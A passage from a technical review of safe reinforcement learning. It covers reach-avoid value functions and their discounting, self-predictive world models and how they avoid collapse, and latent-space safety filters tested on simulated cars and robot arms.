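In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to solve problems with a deadline. They note that avoidance cannot be written as an ordinary reach-avoid task. In their generalised task, the machine succeeds if it reaches the target by the deadline or is in a chosen terminal set at the deadline, provided it has not failed before then. The terminal set supplies the starting values for the same differential equation. The task reduces to avoidance if there is no target and the terminal set includes the whole constraint set, and to ordinary reach-avoid if the terminal set adds nothing to the target.

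### Arrival as a proof of safety

If the target set contains no failures and is controlled invariant, meaning that some action always keeps the machine inside it, then a machine that can reach the target without failing can stay safe forever. For the car and the wall, the target can be all states at rest outside the wall. A car moving at 10 m/s stops in two seconds, which is twenty updates at ten per second. If the car doesn't collide during those twenty updates, no later ones need checking, because a parked car can stay parked. Model predictive shielding relies on this argument when it requires each rollout to end in a known safe set.

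The reach-avoid set of such a target is also controlled invariant and lies inside the safe set. It can be smaller than the safe set, as the jetty example shows, because it leaves out states from which the machine can stay safe but cannot reach the target.

If the machine cannot stay safely in the target, the reach-avoid guarantee covers it only until it arrives. Suppose the target is a parking strip that covers the last two metres before the wall, and g ignores speed. The car from the first example, 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, enters the strip at about 6.3 m/s under full braking. Its reach-avoid value indicates success because it has reached the target without a collision. It then hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) state in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* that the trajectory may leave the target set or the constraint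 set after arrival.

Sometimes a designer wants a requirement to apply only until the system reaches its target. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that must not enter an intersection until it reaches a position where other traffic can see it. The requirement no longer applies after that, so another safety argument must cover what the car does next.

A *reach-avoid-stay* problem requires the machine to reach the target, remain there and never fail. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, solve it in two stages. They first compute the viability kernel of the target by solving an ordinary avoidance problem with the margin min{g, ℓ}, so that leaving the target counts as a failure. They then solve a reach-avoid problem with the kernel as the new target. For the parking strip, the kernel contains only states from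 which the car can still stop before the wall. The car must therefore cross the two-metre line at no more than √20 m/s (about 4.5 m/s), and a car that reaches the strip too fast to stop no longer counts as a success.

Chenevert and colleagues use a sign-preserving discount, which makes the first problem's value exactly zero throughout the kernel and negative outside it. If the second stage used this value as its target function, its policy would gain nothing by reaching the kernel sooner. They therefore keep the computed value where it is negative and replace it with g where it is zero, which makes the new target function positive exactly in the kernel. They prove that, with exact value functions, the second stage finds every state from which the task is possible.

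The final controller switches between two policies. One drives the machine to the kernel, and the other takes over on arrival and keeps it there. The switch is necessary because a machine run by a policy trained only to reach the kernel may leave it again.

Chenevert and colleagues report that, in simulation, their trained networks identify the reach-avoid-stay set with more than 95 per cent accuracy. That figure combines the harmless error of excluding workable states with the dangerous error of including states where the task will fail. Small network errors in the first stage can also exclude part of the kernel, because the correct values inside it are exactly zero.

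Li and colleagues study a stricter version in continuous time, which they call *stabilize-avoid*. The machine must never enter the failure set and, after reaching the target, must converge to a small invariant set inside it. Their method also has two stages, and they tested it on a simulated car with three state variables.

### The discount now errs on the side of caution

Like the avoidance equation, the reach-avoid equation needs a discount before repeated updates reliably converge. Hsu and colleagues introduced the discounted version that made reach-avoid reinforcement learning possible. In the present signs it is

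V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ℓ(x), g(x)} + γ min{ℓ(x), max{g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}}.

If γ is again the probability that the episode continues, an episode that ends now is a success only if the machine is already at the target and not in failure. The discount therefore has the opposite effect from the one it has in avoidance. An early ending counts against a machine that has not failed but has not yet reached the target, whereas avoidance would count the same ending as a success.

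The proof mirrors the one for avoidance. The controller can continue as well as arrive now, so the second minimum in the equation is at least min{ℓ, g}, and averaging it with min{ℓ, g} cannot raise it. The discounted solution therefore never exceeds the true V, and every state it accepts belongs to the true reach-avoid set. Hsu and colleagues also prove that the accepted set grows as γ rises and that, under mild conditions, it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

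The size of the error follows from the same calculation as for avoidance. Suppose the target is k steps away and no failure is near. Let g be +1 at the target and −1 before it, and write Vₖ for the discounted value k steps before arrival. Then V₀ = 1, and each step back gives

Vₖ = −(1 − γ) + γVₖ₋₁, so that 1 + Vₖ = γ(1 + Vₖ₋₁), and therefore Vₖ = 2γᵏ − 1.

At γ = 0.9, V₆ is +0.06 and V₇ is −0.04, so a state seven steps from the target is wrongly excluded even though nothing blocks the machine's path. The exclusion begins at 69 steps when γ = 0.99 and at 6,932 steps when γ = 0.9999.

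Such caution can make a filter useless. At 10 m/s, the car needs twenty updates to stop. With this g and γ = 0.9, its value is 2 × 0.9²⁰ − 1, or about −0.76, even if the wall is a hundred metres away. A filter that relied on this value would prevent the car from driving at 10 m/s anywhere.

If the target is invariant and free of failures, the discounted reach-avoid set lies inside the safe set, and the set accepted by the discounted avoidance solution contains the whole safe set. Both results require exact solutions and correct dynamics.

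A discount that preserves signs avoids excluding distant states. Li and colleagues multiply both functions at time t by e^(−γt), where γ is now a rate greater than zero, and prove that the resulting value function recovers the reach-avoid set exactly for every such γ. Repeated updates still converge to a single solution.

As with avoidance, the drawback is that values shrink towards zero. In discrete time at γ = 0.9, a target a hundred steps away gives a value of 0.00003. A machine that can stay safe forever but never reach the target has a value of exactly zero, so success must mean a value strictly above zero. A trained network is hardly accurate enough to separate such small values from zero. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by solving the differential equation numerically instead of training a network.

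### How well the learned version worked

Hsu and colleagues prove that their learning rule converges to the discounted solution for a finite grid of states and actions. They have no such proof for neural networks, so they tested networks in simulation.

One experiment compared the reach-avoid objective with ordinary reinforcement learning. A particle moves steadily upwards, can steer only left or right, and must reach a box without touching obstacles. Ordinary reinforcement learning did well only when the penalty for a collision was large enough. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, its policies failed to steer around them from a central region below. The reach-avoid policy, which needed no penalty tuning, produced the right outcome nearly everywhere, except near the upper boundary of the reach-avoid set.

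The networks' predictions were less reliable. Hsu and colleagues compared each prediction with what the learned policy did. A false success is a state where the network predicts a safe arrival that the policy does not achieve. The cars in these tests drive at constant speed and can only steer.

| Simulated system | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
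| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacking car against defending car | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The theorem about caution applies only to exact solutions, so it does not rule out these false successes. In the larger systems, errors in the network and its policy outweighed the caution from the discount.

For the two single cars, Hsu and colleagues therefore simulated the learned policy from each state instead of relying on the predicted value, and accepted the state only if the simulated car arrived safely. The false-success rate fell to zero by construction, since the simulation and the test used the same dynamics and the same policy. The check assumes an accurate simulator, but it rejected few states from which the cars could have succeeded, with false-failure rates of 4.8 and 2.5 per cent.

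Simulation is a weaker check when an opponent is involved. In the game with two cars, the researchers took states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, then searched 3¹⁰ coarse sequences of defensive actions in each round. In 33 per cent of the sampled states, some sequence stopped the attacker. The learned defender was not the strongest possible opponent, so beating it did not show that the attacker could beat every defender.

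### Random dynamics and the cost of arriving

A worst-case analysis needs a bound on the disturbance. If the noise has no useful bound, a designer can instead require the machine to reach the target safely with at least some probability p. The exact probability of doing so satisfies its own Bellman equation, but common formulations multiply terms over time, whereas standard reinforcement learning adds rewards. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses an equivalent additive reward, so the ordinary value function equals the reach-avoid probability in the paper's discrete-time model.

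Designers usually also want the machine to use little energy on the way to its goal. If energy use is just another penalty in the sum, a policy may save energy by staying where it is. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to minimise a cost such as energy use subject to a reach-avoid requirement, but only for deterministic systems. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to stochastic systems. Its motivating example is a warehouse vehicle that must, with a probability above a set threshold, reach a loading dock without hitting workers, while using as little battery power as possible.

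Their method rests on a modified Bellman equation. In the present signs, and scaled so that the largest value is 1, ℓ is −1 on the failure set and +1 elsewhere. The target function g is 1 on the target and negative elsewhere. For a fixed policy, the equation is

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max{g(x), γ E[V(x′)]}},

where E is the average over the policy's random choices and the random next state x′. The minimum and maximum clamp the discounted average between g and ℓ. Pan and colleagues prove that if V(x) is positive, the policy reaches the target safely from x with probability at least V(x).

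To see why, take a state outside both sets with a positive value. Since g is negative there, it cannot be the larger term, so V(x) = γE[V(x′)]. Replacing negative next values with zero cannot lower this average. Repeating the step until the run ends shows that V(x) is at most the average of γᵀ over all runs, where T is the arrival time and a run that never arrives safely contributes zero. Since γᵀ is at most 1, this average is at most the probability of success. Reach-avoid supermartingales, a kind of certificate for random systems, also use a condition on the expected next value.

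The bound weakens quickly as the number of steps to the target grows. If a policy always succeeds after T steps, its value is γᵀ. At γ = 0.999, which Pan and colleagues use in training, a policy that takes a thousand steps has a certified success probability of only 37 per cent, although the true probability is 100 per cent. Failures weaken the bound further because they count as −1 instead of zero. An action that leads immediately to the target with probability 0.9 and to failure with probability 0.1 has a value of γ(0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.8.

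To offset the discount, Pan and colleagues divide V by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, but they do not treat the result as a certified bound. By the argument above, the result would still be a lower bound on the true probability if both numbers were exact. In practice, a second network estimates this average from successful runs, and if its estimate is too low, the result can exceed the true probability.

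In states where the corrected figure falls below p, the algorithm trains the policy only to reach the target safely. In other states, it also trains the policy to reduce cost, and it removes the conflicting parts of the two updates. The researchers prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy for this substitute objective, but not that the finished policy meets the threshold p.

In two deterministic simulated tasks, the method reached the target more often than So, Ge and Fan's method after the same number of training iterations. It reached the target in 78.5 per cent of runs on a navigation task, compared with 62.3 per cent for the older method, and in 88.7 per cent of runs with a fixed-wing aircraft, compared with 74.0 per cent. On a simulated hopping robot with 10 per cent noise in its actions, its average cost was 43.2, compared with 65.2 for the older method.

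Much of the gain comes from letting g vary outside the target, which gives the network information before the machine first reaches it. The hopping robot succeeded in 32 per cent of runs with an equation that gives credit only on arrival, and in 94 per cent with the clamped equation. Even the best of these task success rates would be far too low for a vehicle that works among people.

The threshold p works more as a tuning parameter than as a guarantee. The main experiments used p = 0.5, and the measured success rates were well above that. For the hopping robot, p = 0 produced a policy that barely moved. Values between 0.1 and 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate hardly improved.

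## What is a self-predictive world model, and what does it learn?

A robot that sees only camera images lacks the state and equations of motion, so it uses a world model's encoder and predictor in their place. The encoder turns each image into a vector, perhaps a few hundred numbers long, called the *latent state*. A *self-predictive* world model learns both the encoder and the predictor from one task, predicting its own next latent state.

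### One training step

The training data are recordings of a machine at work, consisting of images and the actions between them. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a model that learns from such recordings without rewards or labels. Its encoder turns each image into 192 numbers. Suppose a recording contains an image oₜ, the action uₜ that followed it, and the next image oₜ₊₁. One training step then goes as follows:

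1. The encoder computes the present latent state, zₜ = enc(oₜ).
2. The predictor computes a guess at the next one, ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, uₜ).
3. The encoder computes the latent state of the image that really came next, zₜ₊₁ = enc(oₜ₊₁).
4. The training program measures the squared distance between the two, L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², and slightly adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it.

If latent states had only two numbers, a guess of (0.7, 1.0) and a result of (0.8, 0.9) would give a loss of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

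A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so its latent state lacks the velocity needed in the car example. Predictors therefore usually receive several recent latent states. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, found a large gap in planning success between models trained with one image of context and models trained with two, which are enough to infer velocity.

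### How the loss can reach zero for the wrong reason

Suppose the encoder maps every image to the same vector c. The predictor then only has to output c, and the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible value. But the latent state now carries no information about the world, which is called total collapse.

The loss also falls when the encoder moves only part of the way toward collapse. If the encoder shrinks every latent state to a tenth of its size and the predictor adjusts to match, the loss in the example falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, although the predictions are no more informative. A low loss is therefore poor evidence of a good model. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that training LeWorldModel without the term that prevents collapse reduced its prediction error by four orders of magnitude, but also lowered its success rate at controlling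 simulated machines on all four tasks.

Models that reconstruct their observations avoid total collapse in a different way. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives PlaNet and Dreamer as examples. These models add a decoder, a network that has to reproduce the image from the latent state, and it cannot reproduce different images from one constant vector. However, the loss gives every pixel equal weight, whatever it shows. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a ball three pixels wide covers about a thousandth of the area, so placing it correctly lowers the loss only a little. Reproducing the wallpaper lowers the loss much more, though a self-predictive model doesn't need to reproduce it.

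Terver and colleagues cite a comparison in which DINO-WM, a world model without a decoder, beat DreamerV3 at reaching goals given as images. Dreamer normally learns from rewards, but the test withheld them, so the result does not show which kind of model is better in general.

### Holding the target still

DeepMDP, an early model, predicted its own latent states directly and was prone to collapse, so its designers added image reconstruction. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues found a way to work without reconstruction in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020). They trained agents to play Atari games from screen images, using self-prediction as an extra training objective alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

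Their method computes the prediction target with a second encoder, the *target encoder*. Training never adjusts this encoder to reduce the loss. Its weights instead follow those of the main encoder as a moving average,

θ_target ← τ θ_target + (1 − τ) θ_main.

With τ = 0.99, each update moves the target encoder one per cent of the way towards the main one. Minimising the loss adjusts the prediction to match the target, but not the reverse. The constant encoder still has the lowest possible loss, so the main encoder learns a useful representation only if training does not drift towards that solution.

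The slow average was optional. When Schwarzer and colleagues also trained on randomly shifted and recoloured images, they set τ = 0, which makes the target encoder an exact copy of the main one. They kept the *stop-gradient*, which means that the training program treats the target as fixed when it updates the weights. The reward also helped keep the encoder informative, because the same encoder was used to estimate the game score.

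The agent predicted five steps ahead and had 100,000 steps of play per game, about two hours. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert with the same practice time, its median score over 26 games was 0.415, 55 per cent above the previous best. It beat the human score in seven games. Later agents have scored much higher, but this result established that an agent could learn useful features by predicting its own latent states.

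### Keeping latent states apart

In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed a general design based on the same principle, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). A JEPA model encodes two views of something and predicts one code from the other. Researchers first used the design to learn from partly hidden images and videos. For control, the two views are the scenes before and after an action. Terver and colleagues reserve the term JEPA world model for models whose predictor learns only from errors in latent space, and not from reconstruction or from predicting reward or value. Such models can't rely on reward to keep the encoder from collapsing, so they need another safeguard.

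Some models freeze the encoder and train only the predictor. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on well over 100 million images, and V-JEPA-2-AC, a 2025 model for robot arms, uses an already trained video encoder. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, but it also cannot learn to represent details that its original training missed. Terver and colleagues saw simulated arms get close to a goal and then oscillate, because the last small displacement barely changed the latent state. Adding the arm's joint measurements improved the results.

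Other models penalise latent states that are too alike. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) spells out the arithmetic for a common pair of penalties. One applies whenever the standard deviation of any latent number over a batch of images falls below a target γ. The other applies when two latent numbers vary together, since they then carry the same information twice. A constant encoder has perfect predictions but pays

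λ(γ − √ε),

where λ is the weight of the first penalty and ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability. With λ = γ = 1, that is almost 1. An informative encoder with a total loss of 0.4 beats the constant one, and an informative encoder with a total loss of 1.2 does not. The penalty therefore rules out collapse as the best solution only if some informative encoder can get below that level, which is easier with a larger λ.

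PLDM, an earlier model that trains its encoder from scratch, combines penalties of this kind in a seven-term loss, and Maes and colleagues found its training noisy. The loss for their own model has only two terms, the prediction loss and 0.1 times a penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random lines and measures how far the points on each line are from a bell curve. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this, because a distribution that matches the Gaussian on every line also matches it as a whole. An encoder that gives every input the same latent state gets a large penalty, because its points all fall in one spot on each line.

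Training can also require the latent states to hold information needed for another task. MuZero and Dreamer, for example, use them to predict rewards, which a constant vector cannot do unless the reward never varies. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) instead requires the latent state to retain enough information to recover the machine's actions.

All of these remedies can succeed while the encoder still discards part of the scene. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that most of them control only overall statistics, such as variance. A small test in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) applied LeWorldModel to a scene with two balls, one of which it could control. Its latent states were well spread out, but the distance between two states had almost no correlation with the difference in the controlled ball's position. The correlation with the difference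 in the other ball's position was 0.40.

### How well these models plan

To plan with the model, a planner encodes the present image and an image of the goal. It draws many random action sequences, runs the predictor on each, and scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. The usual search procedure, the cross-entropy method, keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats. The machine carries out the first few actions and plans again from a new image.

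*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) collects success rates on five simulated tasks and adds its own modification, RC-aux. The tasks are moving between two rooms, placing a two-jointed arm, pushing a block into position, getting past a wall and moving a cube.

| Model | Two rooms | Arm | Block | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 96% | 86% |
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | – | 65% |
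| LeWorldModel, with extra training | 88.8% | 82.8% | 91.2% | 52.8% | 72.8% |
| LeWorldModel with RC-aux | 98.0% | 87.2% | 90.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% |

Only the last two rows come from a matched comparison. The first two are earlier baselines, and scores like these depend heavily on the test set-up. For example, DINO-WM scores 96 per cent on the wall task here but 64.1 per cent in the tests by Terver and colleagues.

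No model does best on every task. LeWorldModel did worse than both baselines in the simple two-room task. Maes and colleagues suggest this may be because a scene with so few moving parts does not naturally fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution. LeWorldModel's advantage is speed. It has only 15 million weights and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

The scoring can fail on the wall task because two points on either side of a wall can have similar latent states even though the route between them is long, so the planner heads for the wall. RC-aux trains the model to predict several steps ahead and to predict whether one latent state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Its labels come from recorded trajectories, so a reachable state can be labelled unreachable if the recordings contain only longer routes to it. These changes raised the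 success rate on the wall task by about 31 percentage points but slightly lowered it on the block task.

Terver and colleagues tested design choices for models with frozen encoders. Their best combination beat DINO-WM on all eight tests, scoring 70.2 per cent against 66.0 on the block task and 30.7 per cent against 21.7 on placing objects in a simulated kitchen. Larger networks helped on recordings of real robots but not in simple simulations. They also found that a model can predict the results of long action sequences faithfully and still fail at planning.

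Other tests examine what the latent state contains. Maes and colleagues fitted linear formulas to predict physical quantities from LeWorldModel's latent states in the block task. The predictions had correlations of 0.99 with the block's true position and 0.90 with its angle, compared with 0.94 and 0.75 for PLDM. When they trained a decoder afterwards on the cube task, its images showed the overall scene but lost some finer details, such as the angle of the gripper.

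### Why the stop-gradient works

Maes and colleagues avoid stop-gradients partly because training with them does not in general minimise any well-defined loss. Such training works anyway, and *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why in a simplified setting. The system has n states and follows a fixed policy. The encoder is a table Φ that assigns k numbers to each state, and the predictor is a k × k matrix P. Training runs in continuous time, with infinitely small steps.

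They prove that the matrix ΦᵀΦ stays constant during training if the program uses a stop-gradient on the target and the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder. ΦᵀΦ determines the lengths of the table's k columns and the angles between them, so columns that start out different cannot shrink to zero or merge.

The proof is short. Let z be the present latent state and r the prediction error. Because P is the best predictor, the average of z rᵀ is zero, since otherwise a change to P would reduce the error. With x as the vector that has a 1 for the present state and 0 elsewhere, z equals Φᵀx, and the stop-gradient update changes Φ in proportion to

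−(average of x rᵀ) Pᵀ.

Multiplying this on the left by Φᵀ gives −(average of z rᵀ) Pᵀ, which is zero. Each column of Φ therefore moves at right angles to all the columns, so the columns rotate together, keeping their lengths and the angles between them.

Without the stop-gradient, the encoder can also reduce the loss by shrinking the target. When the latent state is a single number, the squared length of the column falls at a rate of four times the loss, so it keeps falling as long as any prediction error remains.

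Tang and colleagues simulated 100 random systems with two columns that started at right angles. The columns began to line up when they removed the stop-gradient, and also when they added noise to the predictor. They found that the finite step size of real training is enough to cause partial collapse. In practice, the predictor is often a much smaller network than the encoder, so it can come close to its best setting as the encoder changes.

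### Which features the encoder keeps

The encoder can represent only k features, and the theory also predicts which ones it tends to learn. Let M be the transition matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step. An *eigenvector* of M is a feature whose expected next value is its present value times a constant λ, called its *eigenvalue*. A feature is easy to predict one step ahead when λ is close to 1 or −1, and unpredictable when λ = 0.

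Tang and colleagues assume that all states are equally likely, that the columns of Φ start at right angles with length one, and that M is symmetric, so that moving from A to B is as likely as moving from B to A. If the columns are eigenvectors, the loss under the best predictor is then

(k − sum of the k values of λ²) / n.

The columns cannot shrink, so reducing the loss means keeping the features with the largest λ². The researchers prove that training never lowers a quantity that equals the sum of the features' λ² values when the columns are eigenvectors, and that this quantity is highest for the k leading eigenvectors.

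As an example, a machine stands on the left or right side of a workshop, where a warning lamp is on or off. At each step the lamp stays as it is with probability 0.9. The machine either stays or switches sides, each with probability one half. Averaged over the two actions, the transition matrix is:

| From / to | Left, off | Left, on | Right, off | Right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, off | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
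| Left, on | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Right, off | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Right, on | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Let the lamp feature be +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off. Its expected next value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its present value, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The corresponding feature for the machine's side has eigenvalue 0, because the machine is equally likely to be on either side next, whichever side it is on now. A feature that is the same in every state has eigenvalue 1. With k = 2, the best encoder keeps the constant feature and the lamp feature and drops the machine's position, which gives a loss of (2 − 1 − 0.64)/4 = 0.09.

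The constant feature has eigenvalue 1 in every transition matrix, because each row adds up to 1. It therefore takes up one of the k places without distinguishing any states. With k = 1, it would be the only feature, and the encoder would have collapsed completely even though its column kept its length. *R2R2* (2026) nevertheless argues for preserving the constant feature as part of the system's global dynamics.

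### What changes when the predictor knows the action

This analysis leaves out the action, which practical world models give to the predictor. In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeat the analysis with a separate predictor matrix for each action. They also assume that the recorded policy chooses all actions equally often, and that the matrices for the different actions are symmetric and share their eigenvectors. The workshop meets all these conditions.

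Under these assumptions, a predictor that does not receive the action as input favours features according to the square of their average eigenvalue, while one that does receive it uses the average of their squared eigenvalues.

| Feature | Eigenvalue if the machine stays | Eigenvalue if it switches | Square of the average | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
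| Lamp | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Side | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp × side | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

When the predictor is given the action, it can predict the machine's side perfectly. With k = 2, the best encoder now keeps the side and drops the lamp, and its loss falls to zero. The two rankings differ by the variance of the eigenvalue across actions, which is 1 for the side and 0 for the lamp. Giving the predictor the action therefore shifts the encoder towards features that different actions affect differently. In tests with two reinforcement learning algorithms, Khetarpal and colleagues found that the action-conditional version performed better overall. A third version that ranked features by the variance alone did poorly because it discarded features needed to estimate rewards.

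Khetarpal and colleagues call the assumptions they share with the earlier analysis "quite strong and impractical". Symmetry is especially restrictive for safety because it excludes irreversible accidents. It requires every transition to be as likely as its reverse, so if a bag of sweets has some chance of spilling in one step, the spilled sweets must have the same chance of jumping back into the bag.

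Without symmetry, training can make the encoder less informative by the theory's measure. Tang and colleagues construct a three-state system in which training hardly improves the randomly initialized encoder. In random systems without symmetry, training usually still improved the encoder by a large margin. To handle the lack of symmetry, Tang and colleagues train two encoders, one to predict forwards and one to predict backwards. The guarantee for this method requires only that the reversed process also be a valid set of transition probabilities. Even with symmetry, training may settle on features other than the leading ones.

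### From features to returns

The leading features are useful for predicting *returns*, the sums of future rewards that reinforcement learning tries to maximise. Suppose each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one a step earlier. A reward that depends on a feature with eigenvalue λ then contributes

1 + 0.9λ + (0.9λ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9λ)

times its present value to the expected return. For the lamp this factor is about 3.6, and for the side, under the random policy, it is 1. Slowly changing features therefore matter most for long-term returns, and an encoder that ignores the action tends to keep them. But this is only a tendency. If the machine earns a reward only on the right-hand side, an encoder that keeps just the lamp cannot even predict the next reward.

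To choose well, a controller must also estimate how much better one action is than another. Khetarpal and colleagues show that the fixed-policy encoder corresponds to fitting a one-step version of expected returns, and the action-conditional encoder to fitting the returns that follow each action. In their linear tests, the two encoders predicted returns about equally well, but the action-conditional encoder predicted the differences between actions better.

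Good features are not enough to guarantee a good policy. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) study when a learner that sees only images can do nearly as well as one that sees the underlying state. Although they assume that each image uniquely determines the state, they find that many problems that are tractable when the state is visible become intractable with images, in some cases even if the learner knows the underlying dynamics in advance. Their positive result for self-predictive models requires further conditions on what the networks can represent.

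That result bounds the shortfall in expected reward. If rewards add up to at most 1 per run, a policy whose expected reward is within 0.01 of a perfect score can still earn no reward in one run out of a hundred. Neither these analyses nor the loss includes a failure set. If the machine in the workshop must not be on the right while the lamp is on, the action-conditional encoder with k = 2 gives that failure the same latent state as the harmless case with the lamp off.

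## How is a safety filter built inside a learned world model?

A world model gives a safety filter a state and a rule that predicts how the state changes. The filter also needs a margin function, which can come from a classifier trained on labelled images to identify which latent states are failures. Nakamura and colleagues combine these parts in the *latent safety filter*, which solves the safety Bellman equation over latent states.

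### From recordings to a filter

The world model first trains on recordings of the machine. These have to include accidents, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories for the robot arm and the open bag of sweets. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets on the table in the other 150.

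Next, a person labels the images in which a failure is visible. A spill cannot be undone, so one marked frame per trajectory is enough, and everything after it counts as failure. Labelling all the recordings took the lead author about two and a half hours. A small network ℓ(z), the *failure classifier*, then trains on the latent states of these images to minimise

average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failure images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}.

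A safe image adds nothing to this loss once ℓ(z) is at least δ, and a failure image adds nothing once ℓ(z) is at most −δ. δ has to be positive because otherwise a network that always outputs zero would have zero loss. Nobody has to label doomed states, which are much harder to recognise in an image than failures.

The doomed states emerge when reinforcement learning solves the discounted safety equation, with the world model as the simulator:

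V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over u of E[V(z′)]}.

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state, and E is the average over possible values of z′ when the model outputs a probability distribution. Each imagined rollout starts from the encoding of a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent vector may not correspond to any real scene. In the car experiment below, rollouts last only 25 steps, which keeps them from drifting too far from the training data.

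Averaging over outcomes makes the equation weaker than a worst-case analysis. If an action leads with equal probability to a latent state with value 1 and to one with value −0.5, the average is 0.25, so the action seems safe even though failure is unavoidable in half of its outcomes. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst of several sampled predictions could replace the average. The discount does less harm here because they use γ = 0.9999. With margins of +1 and −1 and the arm's 15 steps a second, an exact solution would misjudge only states more than seven minutes from an unavoidable failure.

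At run time, the filter accepts an action if V at the predicted next latent state exceeds a threshold ε, and otherwise switches to the fallback policy. In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the real arm, which leaves some margin for error.

### A car with a known answer

The first experiment uses a problem that can be solved exactly on a grid. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can go straight or turn left or right at 1.25 radians a second. It must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading for the obstacle's centre can avoid a collision only if it starts turning at least √(1.3² − 0.8²), or about 1.02 metres, from that centre.

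Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random actions, each at most 100 steps long. Its inputs were images of the scene and the car's numerical heading. The simulator supplied the failure labels. For comparison, they trained a second filter with the same reinforcement learning software, but gave it the true state, dynamics and margin function. They then checked both filters' value functions against the grid solution.

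| Filter | Safe, rated safe | Unsafe, rated safe | Safe, rated unsafe | Unsafe, rated unsafe | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.9% | 0.987 |
| Latent state | 75.9% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% | 0.984 |

The F1 score combines two fractions, the share of states rated safe that are safe and the share of safe states that the filter rates safe. It treats both kinds of error alike, although rating an unsafe state as safe is the dangerous one. The latent filter was more cautious than the filter given the true state, making that error on about 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 5 per cent.

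The score of 0.984 applies only to the monitor. To test the fallback policies, the researchers started the car in 250 states from which the exact solution can avoid the obstacle. The latent filter's policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of these states, and the other policy did so from 246. A monitor can therefore correctly classify a state as safe even when its fallback policy fails to avoid the obstacle from there.

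The researchers also trained a world model on recordings without any right turns. The resulting filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. It was too cautious because the recordings lacked one way to escape danger. Training on recordings without accidents would be more dangerous, because the model could not learn to predict the accidents that the filter has to prevent.

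### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

In the second experiment, a simulated arm has to lift a green block that stands between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over, so a rule against contact would also forbid safe actions. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks only at step 28, the last step. The value function had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

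Nakamura and colleagues trained the task policy with DreamerV3, using a reward for lifting the block and a penalty for toppling the others. They compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the discounted risk of a future violation and overrides actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier, and each had 50 runs.

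| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
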